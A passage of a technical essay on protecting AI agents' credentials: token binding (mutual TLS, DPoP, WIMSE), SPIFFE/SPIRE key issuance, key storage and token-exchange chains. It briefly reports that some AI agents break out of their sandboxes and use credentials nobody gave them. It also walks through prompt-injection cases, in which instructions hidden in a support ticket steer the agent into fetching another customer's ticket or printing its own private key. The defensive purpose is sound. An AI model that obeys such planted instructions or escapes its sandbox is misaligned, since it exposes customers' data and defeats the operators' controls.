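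A thief who also has the private key succeeds under both RFC 8705 and the draft. Under the draft, the thief opens a new connection with the stolen certificate and key, calculates the exporter value for that connection and signs a valid proof. Krishnan and colleagues concede in their list of remaining risks that an attacker with the key can produce valid proofs. Their claim of an advantage over DPoP has the same weakness, because it compares a thief who has stolen a DPoP key with one who hasn't stolen the TLS key.

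They also argue that DPoP keys are easier to steal, because the agent's own process usually holds them, while a sidecar can hold the TLS key. But a sidecar can also hold a DPoP key and sign the proofs, so the difference depends on where people put their keys.

The draft does have an advantage over certificate-bound tokens when a client resumes an earlier TLS session without signing a handshake. A thief who had copied the session's ticket and secret could resume the session and use a stolen certificate-bound token, if the server still associated the session with the original certificate. The draft would stop this thief, who couldn't sign a proof for the resumed connection's new exporter value. This helps only if the thief could read the session secret but not the private key, which is plausible where separate hardware holds the key.

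The draft also helps against forged certificate headers, because it requires a signature and forbids distant gateways. But a company can get most of this benefit without the draft by having the ticket server terminate its own TLS connections.

RFC 8705 has the resource server check a token's binding. Krishnan and colleagues want the authorization server to check it too, before it exchanges a session-bound token for a new one. This would stop a thief from getting a new token by trading in a stolen one.

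As written, however, this rule doesn't fit the chains of agents it was designed for. Suppose the support agent sends its token to the billing agent, which needs to exchange it for one that the payments agent will accept. The token names the support agent's certificate, so the authorization server is supposed to demand a proof signed with that certificate's key, but the billing agent doesn't have the key. Elsewhere in the draft, the authorization server checks only that the billing agent is the token's intended recipient, and may ask it for a signed statement that it verified the support agent's proof. The draft should say which rule applies. The second is weaker, because the authorization server has to trust the billing agent to have checked the proof.

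Neither RFC 8705 nor the basic form of the draft ties a proof to a particular request, so an attacker who controls software with access to the open connection can send their own requests over it. The draft lets the client add the method, the address and a unique identifier to each proof, but then the client has to sign every request, as in DPoP.

The draft is therefore a small improvement for a company that already uses certificate-bound tokens on direct connections. Someone who steals only a token cannot use it under either scheme.

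### Signatures for 1,000 requests

Suppose the support assistant opens one connection with a full handshake and sends 1,000 requests over it with one token. The table shows how many signatures the client makes and how many times the server verifies one. It leaves out the server's handshake signature, which every method needs, and the issuers' signatures on tokens.

| Method | Client signs | Server verifies |
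|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | 0 | 0 |
| Certificate-bound token | 1 | 1 |
| TLS-session-bound token | 2 | 2 if it keeps a record, 1,001 if it doesn't |
| DPoP | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| WIMSE proof token | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HTTP Message Signatures | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The client with a certificate-bound token signs only the handshake. With a session-bound token, it signs the handshake and one proof. With DPoP, the client signs one more time if the server rejects the first request in order to supply a nonce. If the server signs its responses under HTTP Message Signatures, it makes an additional 1,000 signatures.

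Krishnan and colleagues' figure of one proof per connection is a little optimistic for long runs. In their June version, they recommend that servers reject proofs more than five minutes old. A server that keeps no record of earlier checks would then refuse the proof, so a client that spread its requests over an hour would have to sign about 12 proofs. They had earlier presented the saving in verification as a clear advantage over DPoP, but in the June version they state that it depends on the server keeping such a record.

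The result also depends on how the client uses its connections. If the 1,000 requests carried tokens for 100 users, the session-bound method would need 101 signatures, while certificate-bound tokens would still need one. If the client opened a new connection with a full handshake for every request, certificate-bound tokens would need 1,000 signatures and session-bound tokens 2,000, while DPoP would still need 1,000. Mutual TLS therefore requires far fewer signatures than DPoP when agent software reuses its connections, but no fewer when it opens a new one for every request.

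A thief who has both the token and the private key it depends on can defeat every method in the next table, so the last column lists other weaknesses.

| Method | What the proof is tied to | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate-bound token | The client's certificate and a connection opened with it | Behind a gateway, if an attacker can forge the certificate header; honest clients also need new tokens after each certificate renewal |
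| DPoP | The client's key, the token, the method and the address | When an attacker changes the body, reuses a recent proof or, without nonces, makes proofs in advance; at services that treat the token as a bearer token |
| WIMSE proof token | The program's key and identity, the address and the tokens sent with the request | When an attacker changes the body or reuses a proof before it expires |
| HTTP Message Signatures | The program's key and identity, and the signed parts of the request, including the body | When an attacker resends a whole request in time; when an honest gateway changes a signed part |
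| Token Binding | The client's key for one website, and the connection | Browsers no longer support it |
| TLS-session-bound token | The client's certificate, the token and the connection | Behind distant gateways and in browsers, where it can't be used; against an attacker with access to the open connection |

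## How agents get private keys and where the keys are kept

Once a token is bound to a private key, the key is the secret worth stealing. The protection therefore depends on how the support assistant gets its key and where it keeps it.

A developer could generate a key and paste it into the agent's configuration, as many do with API keys. Like an API key, it would then end up in backups and perhaps in a code repository, and somebody would have to remember to replace it. A vault, a service that stores secrets and hands them to programs, doesn't fully solve this, because the agent needs a credential to open the vault. Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, calls that first secret "credential zero".

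A desktop application can make its own key when the user first starts it, but then nobody vouches for the application. A company that runs agents on its own servers has a better option, because the platform that starts a program already has a good deal of information about it. The company can rely on that information instead of a first secret.

### A certificate without a first secret

Engineers call a program that runs for a particular purpose a workload, and its name and credential a workload identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of specifications for such identities. Under SPIFFE, the support assistant's name might be `spiffe://example.com/support-agent`. SPIRE is software that implements the specifications, with a central server that signs certificates and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent", though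 it has nothing to do with AI.)

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a program gets its certificate. For the support assistant, the process would go roughly like this.

1. An operator registers the assistant's name with the SPIRE server, along with the conditions that a program must meet to receive it.
2. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it typically hands over an identity document from Amazon, which the server checks with Amazon. Elsewhere it might use a key in a security chip, or a code that works only once.
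3. The server gives the helper a certificate of its own and the list of programs that may run on that machine.
4. The helper makes a key pair for the assistant, and the server signs a certificate for it.
5. The assistant starts and asks the helper for its identity over a local connection. It sends no password.
6. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up that process's properties, such as its user account and file path.
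7. If the properties meet the conditions, the helper gives the assistant the certificate and the private key.

Steps 2 and 6 are called attestation. Vega adds that the private key never crosses the network, because the helper generates it on the machine where the assistant runs.

The conditions can be narrow. Vega's example is a payments service on Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines in isolated packages called containers. The service gets its name only if it runs on an Amazon machine in a certain security group, in a certain section of Kubernetes, under a certain service account, and from a certain container image.

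A certificate from SPIRE lasts one hour by default. The helper supplies a new key and certificate before the old ones expire, so nobody has to track renewal dates. However, the agent software must replace any tokens bound to the old certificate.

Vega writes that an attacker can't reuse a stolen key after it expires. The expiry date belongs to the certificate, so this holds only if the service checks that date. If it does, a thief can't use a key from last week's backup. The one-hour limit does much less against malware that stays on the machine, because it can collect each new key as it arrives.

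The SPIRE server is itself an obvious target. According to Vega, an attacker who gets into its database could register malicious programs or add their own keys to the list that other programs trust. Some companies have SPIRE sign under a higher certificate authority, and an attacker who compromises that authority compromises every identity beneath it. Vega suggests dividing programs into smaller groups under different authorities to limit the damage.

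### What the checks establish

A SPIRE certificate shows that the program that received it met the operator's conditions, which means it ran on an approved machine, under the right account, and perhaps from the right image. An impostor on a rented server elsewhere therefore can't get a certificate in the assistant's name. Neither can another program on the same machine, if the conditions distinguish it from the assistant.

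However, the evidence comes from the operating system and the platform, so an attacker who controls the operating system can supply false evidence. Vega also warned in 2020 that SPIRE's configuration for Kubernetes didn't verify the identity of the local Kubernetes component it queried about each program, though operators could turn that verification on.

The checks don't cover what the program is doing. The properties in SPIFFE's description mostly concern how and where a process was started, so Vega's claim that SPIRE's design continuously verifies every program's integrity seems too strong. An assistant that has just read a ticket containing hidden commands has the same account and file path as before, so it gets its next certificate as usual. SPIFFE and SPIRE also leave other software to decide what a program may do once it has identified itself.

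SPIRE can't distinguish between two agents that run in the same process. Suppose the company runs its support agent and billing agent in one process. The helper starts from the process ID, so it finds the same properties for both agents and returns the same certificate. If a refund request then reaches the payments service, the certificate doesn't identify which agent sent it.

Engineers discussed a similar problem at an IETF meeting in July 2026. Karthik Rampalli described agents that start sub-agents, which act with the first agent's credentials, so every request seems to come from the first agent. One participant asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession. Agents running in the same process can share one easily, because any code there can generally use any key in the process's memory.

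Separate copies of an agent can be hard to distinguish too. Two copies that meet the same conditions get the same name, and if they run on the same machine they may get the same certificate, because the helper serves certificates from a cache. *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* shows that the IETF's definitions of a workload differ. The WIMSE working group's charter defines a workload as one running instance of a program, while its architecture draft allows a workload to have several instances. An operator who wants to know which copy made a request has to give each copy its own process and its own registered name.

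### Treating AI agents as workloads

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues applies this machinery to AI agents. It treats an agent as a workload, so a company can identify it like any other program and use OAuth for its permissions. According to IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), they justified this approach at a June meeting by arguing that AI is software and that people tend to invent new "AI" protocols for problems that existing standards already address. In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, they call the problem an "assembly gap", meaning that the parts exist but nobody had put them together.

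The WIMSE group has since adopted the work by Kasselman and colleagues and continues it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. In the last version under the old name, dated 6 July 2026, Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have exactly one identifier and a credential that cryptographically ties the agent to it. The credential must have an expiry date and should be short-lived. The agent also uses it to log in to the authorization server, instead of using a fixed client secret of the kind that attackers used ARTEX to look for on GitHub.

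The draft calls static API keys an antipattern because they don't meet these requirements, but it accepts the JWT-SVID, a signed SPIFFE token that contains a program's name. A JWT-SVID is much better than an API key because it identifies the program and expires soon. It is still a bearer credential, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires. Accepting it fits poorly with the draft's own statement that an identifier isn't enough unless the recipient can verify that the agent controls it. The issuer's signature shows that the name is genuine, but not that the sender is the program with that name.

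Vega advises programs to use certificates whenever possible, and to use these bearer tokens only where something like a load balancer prevents direct mutual TLS. That was reasonable advice in 2020, but the newer Workload Identity Token also passes through a load balancer and comes with a proof of possession, so the case for the bearer version is weaker now. The WIMSE group was still finishing the newer format in July, which may be why Kasselman and colleagues keep both.

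A second exception may matter more in practice. Some services accept none of these credentials, so the draft lets an agent trade its credential for one they do accept. If the agent gets a bearer token in return, a thief who steals that token can use it even if the agent's key is secure.

### Agents from outside the company

The premise that agents are workloads has critics. Yaron Sheffer, who supports the draft, says in a review quoted by Bu (2026) in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth* that the model suits programs a company builds and runs itself. He considers it less suitable for an agent the company buys or rents from a vendor, because the company may be unable to inspect the agent's machine or install a credential there. At the July meeting, one participant objected that the draft conflates definitions, and another asked whether an agent with only a client ID and a secret is a workload.

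*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026), a separate proposal written partly by engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI, would have the vendor's platform sign a statement for each agent it hosts. The statement names the agent with an identifier that the platform never gives to another. The agent presents the statement to the customer's authorization server, which an administrator has configured once to trust the platform. The server can then issue a token to an agent that is new to it, subject to its own policy.

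This could save administrators a lot of work when a platform starts thousands of agents. The proposal covers only agents that act in their own name, so Maria's assistant would need another mechanism to act for her. The customer also has to trust the platform to identify each agent correctly. Knowing which agent requested a token doesn't protect the token after it is issued, so the authorization server would still have to bind it to a key.

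### Keeping the key from the model

The July version includes the rule that the model must not have access to the agent's credentials, as Sheffer's review had asked.

In replying to the review, Bu proposed going further and putting the keys, the token exchange and the signing behind a separate component that enforces a policy. The agent would send narrow requests to this component, which could refuse them. For example, it might fetch ticket 4127 for the customer who opened it, but refuse to fetch another customer's ticket. Unfortunately, the July version doesn't require such a component. Its rule alone protects only the key, while Bu's version would also limit what a misled model can do with the key.

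SPIRE makes the rule easy to break by accident. The helper gives a key to any program that meets the conditions, and an agent's command-line tool often runs commands under the agent's account and in its container. A hidden instruction could therefore lead the model to run a command that asks the helper for the assistant's certificate and key. If the conditions cover only the account and the container, the helper would supply both, and the key would appear in the command's output, where the model can read it. Adding the program's file path to the conditions would exclude most such commands. Running the tool in a different container, under a different account, would be safer.

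### Four places for the key

The simplest place to keep a private key is in a file beside the token. Any program running under the same account can normally read both files, so an infostealer takes them together, and binding the token to the key gives almost no protection. A stolen backup also contains both. An attacker who can only influence the model's instructions can copy the key if the agent has a tool that reads files and a way to send out their contents. If the agent lacks either, the attacker can still get it to make requests with the key.

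SPIRE usually passes the key to the AI agent's own process, which can hold it in memory without saving it to disk. A stolen disk backup then won't contain the key, though a crash dump may. Malware running under the agent's account can often read the process's memory, and malware with administrator rights can read it in any case. An attacker who steers the model usually can't copy the key from memory with an ordinary file-reading tool, but might be able to if the agent lets the model run code or commands.

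A separate process, such as a sidecar, can hold the key instead. Vega describes a proxy, such as Envoy, that opens mutual TLS connections for a program. The assistant sends its request to the sidecar over a local connection, and the sidecar completes the handshake with the ticket server. The assistant's token requests must also go through the sidecar so that the authorization server binds the tokens to the sidecar's certificate. If the assistant crashes, the crash dump may contain its token but not the key. An attacker who takes over the assistant's process can send requests through the sidecar, but needs administrator rights or a way out of the container to copy the key.

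Two configuration mistakes can undo this separation. The first is giving the sidecar and the assistant the same SPIRE conditions, which lets the assistant request the key directly. In Vega's payments example, a sidecar would probably share the machine, Kubernetes namespace and service account with the program it serves, so only the container image would distinguish them. The second is letting any program on the machine connect to the sidecar. An intruder who can't read the key could then use it without breaking into the assistant.

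The last option is hardware that never releases the key, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. The chip generates the key and signs with it on request. Unless the hardware has a flaw, not even an administrator can copy the key, though an attacker on the machine may still get the chip to sign. Kasselman and colleagues write that such hardware reduces the risk of a key leaving the machine, but they leave its use optional.

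Using a TPM with SPIRE does not give the assistant's key this protection. In step 2 above, the chip's key identifies the machine. The helper makes a separate key for the assistant and passes it over the local connection, so the assistant's key ends up in ordinary memory.

The table compares these places for each kind of attacker introduced at the start. The column for an attacker who already has the key covers how they might have got it, through a stolen backup or crash dump.

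| Where the key is | Attacker has only the token | Attacker gets a backup or crash dump | Attacker runs code on the agent's machine | Attacker steers the model | Attacker controls a server or the token issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File beside the token | Can't reach it | Copies it | Copies it | Copies it if a tool can read the file; otherwise can only get the agent to use it | Can't reach it |
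| Agent's own process | Can't reach it | Copies it from a crash dump | Usually copies it | Can usually only get the agent to use it | Can't reach it |
| Sidecar | Can't reach it | Copies it only if the dump includes the sidecar's memory | Can only use it through the sidecar, unless the attacker has administrator rights | Can only get the agent to use it | Can't reach it |
| Hardware | Can't reach it | Can't copy it | Can only request signatures | Can only get the agent to use it | Can't reach it |

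The risks are greater than the last column suggests. A hostile ticket server never receives the key, because the client sends only signatures, but it can steer the model by putting instructions in its answers. A hostile authorization server doesn't need the agent's key, because it can issue a new token and bind it to its own key.

The best choice depends on the machine. On a company server, a sidecar in its own container is a sensible minimum that requires no special hardware. On a developer's laptop, nearly everything runs under the developer's account, including any malware installed by mistake. A second process under that account adds little protection, so keeping the key in hardware is more useful there. It would defeat an infostealer that copies what it finds and sends it to a thief elsewhere. Laptops also need a different way to check the agent's surroundings. The IETF draft's authors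 suggested at the June meeting that companies might use their device management software for this.

Security chips tend to sign much more slowly than software. DPoP needs a signature for every request, while mutual TLS needs only one for each full handshake, so a company that wants to keep its agents' keys in hardware has a reason to prefer mutual TLS.

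## Attacks that binding does not stop, and other defences against them

The support assistant must be able to use its private key, wherever the company keeps it. An attacker who steers the assistant, or runs code beside it, can therefore get valid proofs without copying the key. An attacker may also get the authorization server to issue a new token bound to the attacker's own key. The ticket server's binding check succeeds in all these cases, so other controls have to stop the attack.

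### Harmful requests with valid proofs

Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a ticket, telling the assistant to fetch another customer's ticket and include it in the reply. If the model complies, the agent software opens its usual mutual TLS connection, sends its own token and requests the second ticket. The certificate matches the token, and the token's scope covers reading tickets. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, write that every current method authenticates the "container" of an agent, such as its certificate or token, but does not establish what the agent will do next.

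The simplest remedy is to give the agent fewer permissions. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?*, a guide to authorization in MCP, recommends separate scopes for reading, writing and deleting, and no scope as broad as "admin". An agent that can only read tickets can't close them, even if a customer writes instructions to close them. Tokens tend to gain scopes during a long run. A client can drop a scope by leaving it out when it refreshes the token, though some clients may not support this.

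Otsuka and colleagues criticise MCP for having no authentication for individual tools, which they say lets an agent that logs in to a server use every tool there. This slightly overstates the problem, because a server can require a different scope for each tool, although its developers have to build that check.

Scopes are too coarse to stop the attack above, because permission to read tickets covers both tickets. A component outside the model has to check that the requested ticket belongs to the customer the assistant is serving. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an MCP tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision behind it, so the ticket server may be unable to make this check from the request alone. The agent software can make it if it records the customer at the start of the run and prevents the model from changing the record.

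Servers need a similar check on the identifiers they hand out. MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that must remember something between requests, such as a half-finished refund, gives the client an identifier to send back with the next tool call. An attacker with their own account, token and key could send another user's identifier, and the proof would still be valid. MCP's security guidance forbids servers from treating possession of an identifier as authentication. It suggests storing each identifier under the user ID from the verified token, so it works for no one else.

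Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose putting finer limits into the token. In their example, a user gives a coordinating agent $5,000 to plan a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. The coordinator gives a flight agent a token with a $1,500 limit that lets it hold seats but not pay for them. The coordinator issues payment tokens, with more precise amounts, only after the user has seen the whole plan. A hijacked flight agent could still hold the wrong seats, but it couldn't spend the money meant for the hotel.

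The company can ask a person to approve each action that is hard to undo, such as a large refund. If the agent software shows a dialog and then sends the request with a token that already permits refunds, an attacker who gets past the dialog can make refunds without approval. Kasselman and colleagues therefore don't count a click in the agent's own interface as authorization. They want the authorization server to ask the user through a separate channel, such as a phone notification, and to issue a grant only after the user agrees, so that the agent has no usable token until then.

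The standard they suggest for this, CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), has two limits. Kasselman and colleagues concede that it fits poorly when approval is needed mid-task, because only the client can start the process. Otsuka and colleagues add that people can't approve requests as fast as agents make them. A company should probably reserve approvals for a few kinds of action. The notification has to show the real amount and recipient, because a summary written by a misled model may be wrong.

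Even without an attacker, an agent might use credentials that nobody gave it if it breaks out of its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that this kind of behavior has become less common in Anthropic's newest model.

### Code that asks the key holder to sign

An attacker who runs code on the assistant's machine can use the assistant's key while the machine is running, even if the key is in a security chip. If malware copies a token from Maria's laptop, the thief can't use the token while the laptop is shut, unless the service accepts DPoP proofs without nonces and the malware prepared some in advance.

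Isolation makes it harder for hostile code to reach the key holder. On a developer's machine, much of that code arrives as local MCP servers, which run with the same privileges as the client that starts them. Model Context Protocol recommends running these servers in a sandbox with little access to files and the network. It also requires a client to show the user the exact, complete command and get explicit approval before a one-click install. I doubt many users can judge a long command, so the sandbox seems more dependable than user approval.

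The second remedy is to limit what the key holder will sign, and the possible limits depend on the binding method. A security chip that signs a TLS handshake receives only a hash, so it can't determine which server the client is contacting, and the client can send any number of requests once the connection is open. Limits on mutual TLS must therefore be enforced by the software that carries the requests, such as a sidecar. With DPoP, the signer can read the address and HTTP method and count the proofs, but every tool call to an MCP server has the same address and method. A signer that uses HTTP Message Signatures can inspect the tool's name and arguments, as long as it receives the whole request and computes the body's hash itself.

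A useful limit for the support assistant might let it connect only to the ticket server and the authorization server, and retrieve no more than 200 tickets an hour. The hourly limit should count tickets rather than requests, because a single request can cover thousands of records, as did one query in the Drift theft that was for up to 10,000 support cases.

Subramanian and Sengupta describe a signer of this kind, which they call a credential wallet. It runs as a separate process, accepts only requests in a fixed format, and never gives the agent the raw credential. They recommend that the wallet give the same message for every refusal. If it explained that an amount was too high, hostile code could try smaller amounts until it found the limit. But an honest agent gets no explanation either, so developers will need a separate log to find out why a request failed.

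A token vault similarly stores the credentials and gives the agent a handle, a reference that means nothing to other services. To call the ticket server, the agent presents the handle to the vault, which either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. Otsuka and colleagues write that a thief who copies the agent's data gets nothing usable, but this is true only if the vault checks who presents the handle. Otherwise the handle is another bearer credential. Even with that check, code on the agent's machine can present the handle, so the vault needs the same limits as the wallet.

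Every method of binding depends on nobody being able to forge a signature without the private key. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses extend to any signature scheme used for binding. The companies said that the findings leave the US government's post-quantum standards intact and pose no immediate threat to the public.

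### New tokens bound to the thief's key

The authorization server binds a token to whatever key the client presents. A thief who can impersonate the client can therefore present their own key and get a token that only the thief can use.

A thief can get a new token with only a stolen client secret. The attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub were looking for such secrets. The thief generates a key and a self-signed certificate, connects to the authorization server over mutual TLS, and sends the stolen secret with the request. The authorization server binds the new token to the thief's certificate, so the ticket server accepts it.

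The remedy is to make the client log in with a key as well, using its short-lived workload credential as Kasselman and colleagues propose. A thief who finds a client secret in an old configuration file then can't log in with it. Two mistakes could bring the problem back:

- The company adds the new login method but leaves the old secret active. The thief uses the secret.
- The agent logs in with a JWT-SVID, the SPIFFE token that anyone who copies it can use. A thief with a fresh copy could request a token for their own key before the copy expires.

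The server can reduce the second risk by binding the new token only to a key that it already associates with the agent.

Better client authentication does little when the user approves the attacker's own client. That client authenticates under its own name, and the token it receives is properly bound to its own key. Requiring passkeys, which resist phishing, doesn't help much either, because the user is logging in on the real login page.

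Sometimes the user doesn't see a request for approval. Model Context Protocol describes an attack on MCP servers that give clients access to another company's service. It is a case of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, a calendar server might connect many MCP clients to an outside calendar provider and always use the same client ID with that provider.

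1. Maria connects her assistant to the calendar server. The provider asks for her consent and leaves a cookie in her browser to record that she approved this client ID.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the calendar server and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends Maria a link that starts a login for the new client.
4. Maria clicks the link, and the calendar server sends her browser to the provider under the same client ID as before.
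5. The provider finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
6. The calendar server sends a login code to the attacker's return address.
7. The attacker redeems the code for a token and can use the calendar as Maria.

The random secret that normally protects the code does not stop this attack, because the attacker created the login link and chose the secret. Binding does not stop it either. The attacker binds the new token to their own key, and the calendar server's token for the provider stays bound to the calendar server's key, so every proof in the attack is genuine.

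To stop it, the Model Context Protocol requires the calendar server to ask the user for consent itself, once for each client, before it sends the browser to the provider. The server must keep a list of the clients each user has approved. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions requested and the return address. The server must also prevent other websites from embedding the page, because they could trick the user into clicking "approve". If the server records the approval in a cookie, the cookie must name the specific client.

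The server ties each login to the user's browser with a random value stored in a cookie. It must not set this cookie until the user approves on the consent page. Otherwise, an attacker can build a link that skips that page.

This leaves the decision to Maria, who may still get it wrong. The attacker chooses the client's name at registration and can call it "Support Assistant". Only the return address is likely to look odd, and few people will read it. A company with a known set of agents can do better by registering them in advance and refusing all others. Stack Overflow also says such a company doesn't need open registration, though its reason is convenience.

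### A chain of three agents

Maria asks the support agent for a refund. The support agent calls the billing agent, which calls the payments agent, which calls the refund service at the company's bank. With token exchange, each agent gets its own token for the next call.

| Token | Holder | Accepted by | Agents named in it | Bound to the key of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support agent | Billing agent | Support | Support agent |
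| 2 | Billing agent | Payments agent | Billing, support | Billing agent |
| 3 | Payments agent | Refund service | Payments, billing, support | Payments agent |

To get token 2, the billing agent connects to the authorization server over mutual TLS with its own certificate and submits token 1. The server checks that token 1 is meant for the billing agent, then issues token 2 with the hash of the certificate from this connection. The server must not copy the hash from token 1, because token 2 would then need the support agent's key, which the billing agent doesn't have. A developer in a hurry might fix the broken chain by leaving the hash out, but token 2 would then be a bearer token.

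A thief needs only one such token. If token 2 has no hash and the billing agent writes it to a log, anyone who reads the log can use it from any computer to ask the payments agent for a refund. The bindings on tokens 1 and 3 do not prevent this. The payments agent will even exchange the stolen token for a correctly bound token 3, because it treats the caller as the billing agent.

It is worse if the bank at the end of the chain accepts only an API key, because a thief who copies the key doesn't need any of the three tokens. The key probably covers refunds for every customer, and the bank's log will show neither Maria nor the agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, so this arrangement is probably not rare. The company can at least keep the key in a vault that calls the bank itself.

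When the bank belongs to another organisation with its own authorization server, Kasselman and colleagues recommend two exchanges. The payments agent first trades its token for a signed grant, then presents the grant to the bank's authorization server, which issues the final token. An attacker could also steal the grant in transit, so the bank's server should make the agent log in with its key before accepting the grant, and bind the final token to that key.

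Token 3 also has to record how the request got there. The standard for token exchange does this with an "act" field, short for "actor", which can contain further "act" fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "aud": "https://refunds.example.com",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "billing-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
    }
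  },
  "cnf": { "x5t#S256": "(hash of the payments agent's certificate)" }
}
```

The outermost name is the agent making the current call. The refund service receives no proof from the billing or support agent, so it relies on the authorization server for the other names. Dalugoda (2026) objects in *HDP* that each exchange produces a new token, so no single document carries signatures from the whole chain. In his protocol, a record of Maria's original authorization travels with the task, and every agent adds a signed entry that covers all earlier ones. Anyone can check the record offline with one public key.

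In the current version, however, every signature uses the key of whoever issued the record. Either every agent holds that key and can forge entries for the others, or the agents must ask the issuer for each signature and lose some of the independence from a central server that the protocol is meant to provide. Dalugoda plans separate keys for the next version. He also says that the protocol doesn't prevent prompt injection. A misled agent can add a genuine entry that falsely describes what it is doing.

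Each step in a chain should also narrow the permissions. Otsuka and colleagues write that services lack a common vocabulary for comparing scopes, so a service may not be able to tell whether "billing:adjust" is narrower than "refunds:create". Numbers are easier to compare, as in Subramanian and Sengupta's travel budget, but checking that each token is narrower than its parent doesn't limit what the agents spend in total. If the coordinator with $5,000 gave four agents $1,500 each, every token would pass the check and the agents could spend $6,000 together. Somebody has to keep a running total, and the party that takes the payments is best placed to do it.

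### Token passthrough

Some MCP servers skip token exchange and forward the client's token to the service behind them. MCP forbids this practice, called token passthrough, and a server must accept only tokens issued for it.

When an MCP server passes a client's token on to the service behind it, the server may be unable to read the token or tell its clients apart, and the service's log may attribute requests to the wrong party. The service may also treat the token as checked when the MCP server hasn't checked it, in which case a thief with a stolen token can copy data through the server. Rate limits that depend on the token's audience may also fail.

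Binding should make passthrough fail. If the token is bound to the assistant's certificate, the MCP server can't prove to the service behind it that it holds the matching key, so the service refuses the request. Operators may mistake this refusal for a fault and switch the check off. The proper fix is for the MCP server to exchange the token for a new one, which can name the service, the client and the MCP server so the service can take all three into account.

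### Transaction tokens

The refund service may consist of a dozen small programs that call one another. Passing token 3 among them would put it in many more logs and crash dumps. Kasselman and colleagues describe how an insider could then use it, for example to start another transaction with a larger amount.

One recommended defence is to exchange the access token for a transaction token at the system's entrance. For a $40 refund on Maria's order, the transaction token would contain the amount, her identity, a unique transaction identifier, and details about the caller, such as its internet address. Programs inside the system accept it only for this refund. A thief can't change the amount to $4,000, because the issuer signed the token, and can't use it at the entrance, because it isn't an access token.

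A thief inside the system might still send the same transaction token again. The program that makes the payment has to remember the token's identifier and refuse a repeat, at least until the token expires, to avoid paying Maria twice. The calling program can also show that it holds a particular key by signing a WIMSE proof that includes a hash of the transaction token. Neither measure helps if hidden instructions led the support agent to request a refund that Maria never wanted, because the transaction token then protects that refund just as it would a legitimate one.

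### How long a stolen token lasts

Many services don't support binding, so a thief can use a stolen bearer token there, but only until it expires. A thief who steals a 5-minute token at a random moment in its lifetime has an average of 2.5 minutes to use it. For a 60-minute token, the average is 30 minutes. Short lifetimes help more if the thief is slow, as the next table shows.

| Delay before first use | 5-minute tokens still valid | Average time left on them | 60-minute tokens still valid | Average time left on them |
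|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.5 minutes | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 60% | 1.5 minutes | 97% | 29 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 0% | None | 83% | 25 minutes |

A person who finds tokens in yesterday's log can't use them, whether they lasted 60 minutes or 5. Someone who receives log entries a few minutes late can use most 60-minute tokens but few 5-minute ones. Even with 5-minute tokens, a program that uses each token at once, as TeamPCP's malware could, still has time for 150 requests at one request a second. The shorter lifetime adds modest overhead, since over an eight-hour run the client needs 96 access tokens for each service instead of 8.

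A stolen refresh token cancels the benefit of short-lived access tokens, because the thief can keep redeeming it for new ones. Over the 12 days that the Drift thief had, a working refresh token could yield 288 one-hour access tokens or 3,456 five-minute ones, with uninterrupted access either way. A company that shortens its access tokens therefore also has to protect its refresh tokens, by binding them or by making the client log in with a key to redeem them.

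Rotation is the usual substitute where neither is possible. Oracle's Access Manager, for example, revokes all the refresh tokens it has issued when an old one reappears. But the revocation may come late. If a thief copies Maria's refresh token and redeems it at six on Friday evening, and her assistant next needs it at nine on Monday morning, the thief has 63 hours of access. If she has stopped using the assistant, the theft may never be detected this way.

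Rotation also produces false alarms. A legitimate client may reuse an old refresh token if a network fault loses the server's reply, or if two copies of an agent share the same storage. The user then has to log in again even though no token was stolen, and may not be there to do so if the agent runs overnight.

### Audience and address limits

An audience limit makes a token valid at only one service and needs no cryptography on the client's side. It stops an attack that binding alone can miss. If somebody tricks an agent into calling the wrong internal service, the agent can use a certificate-bound token there with a valid proof, because binding doesn't limit which services accept the token. With an audience limit, that service rejects the token. The limit doesn't stop a thief who copied the token from a log and sends it to the intended service, but binding helps in that case.

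To protect against counterfeit servers, the IETF's OAuth security advice recommends setting a token's audience to the web address where the client will actually send requests. An authorization server with a complete list of its genuine services can also refuse to issue tokens for any other address. This would suit a company with a dozen internal MCP servers, but it is less practical for a public authorization server whose users keep connecting to new services.

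Audience limits and binding also help when an attacker breaks into the ticket server. An attacker with full control of the server can read every ticket without a token, but either control makes the tokens that clients send there useless elsewhere. If the attacker can only read the server's logs, binding may also prevent replay at the ticket server, while an audience limit doesn't.

With address limits, a service accepts a token only from known internet addresses. These limits suit agents that run on servers with fixed addresses, as Drift did, and need no change to the token or the client. They work poorly for laptops, which move between networks, and for shared platforms, where a thief's requests can come from the same company's addresses as the genuine ones, as in Mitiga's demonstration.

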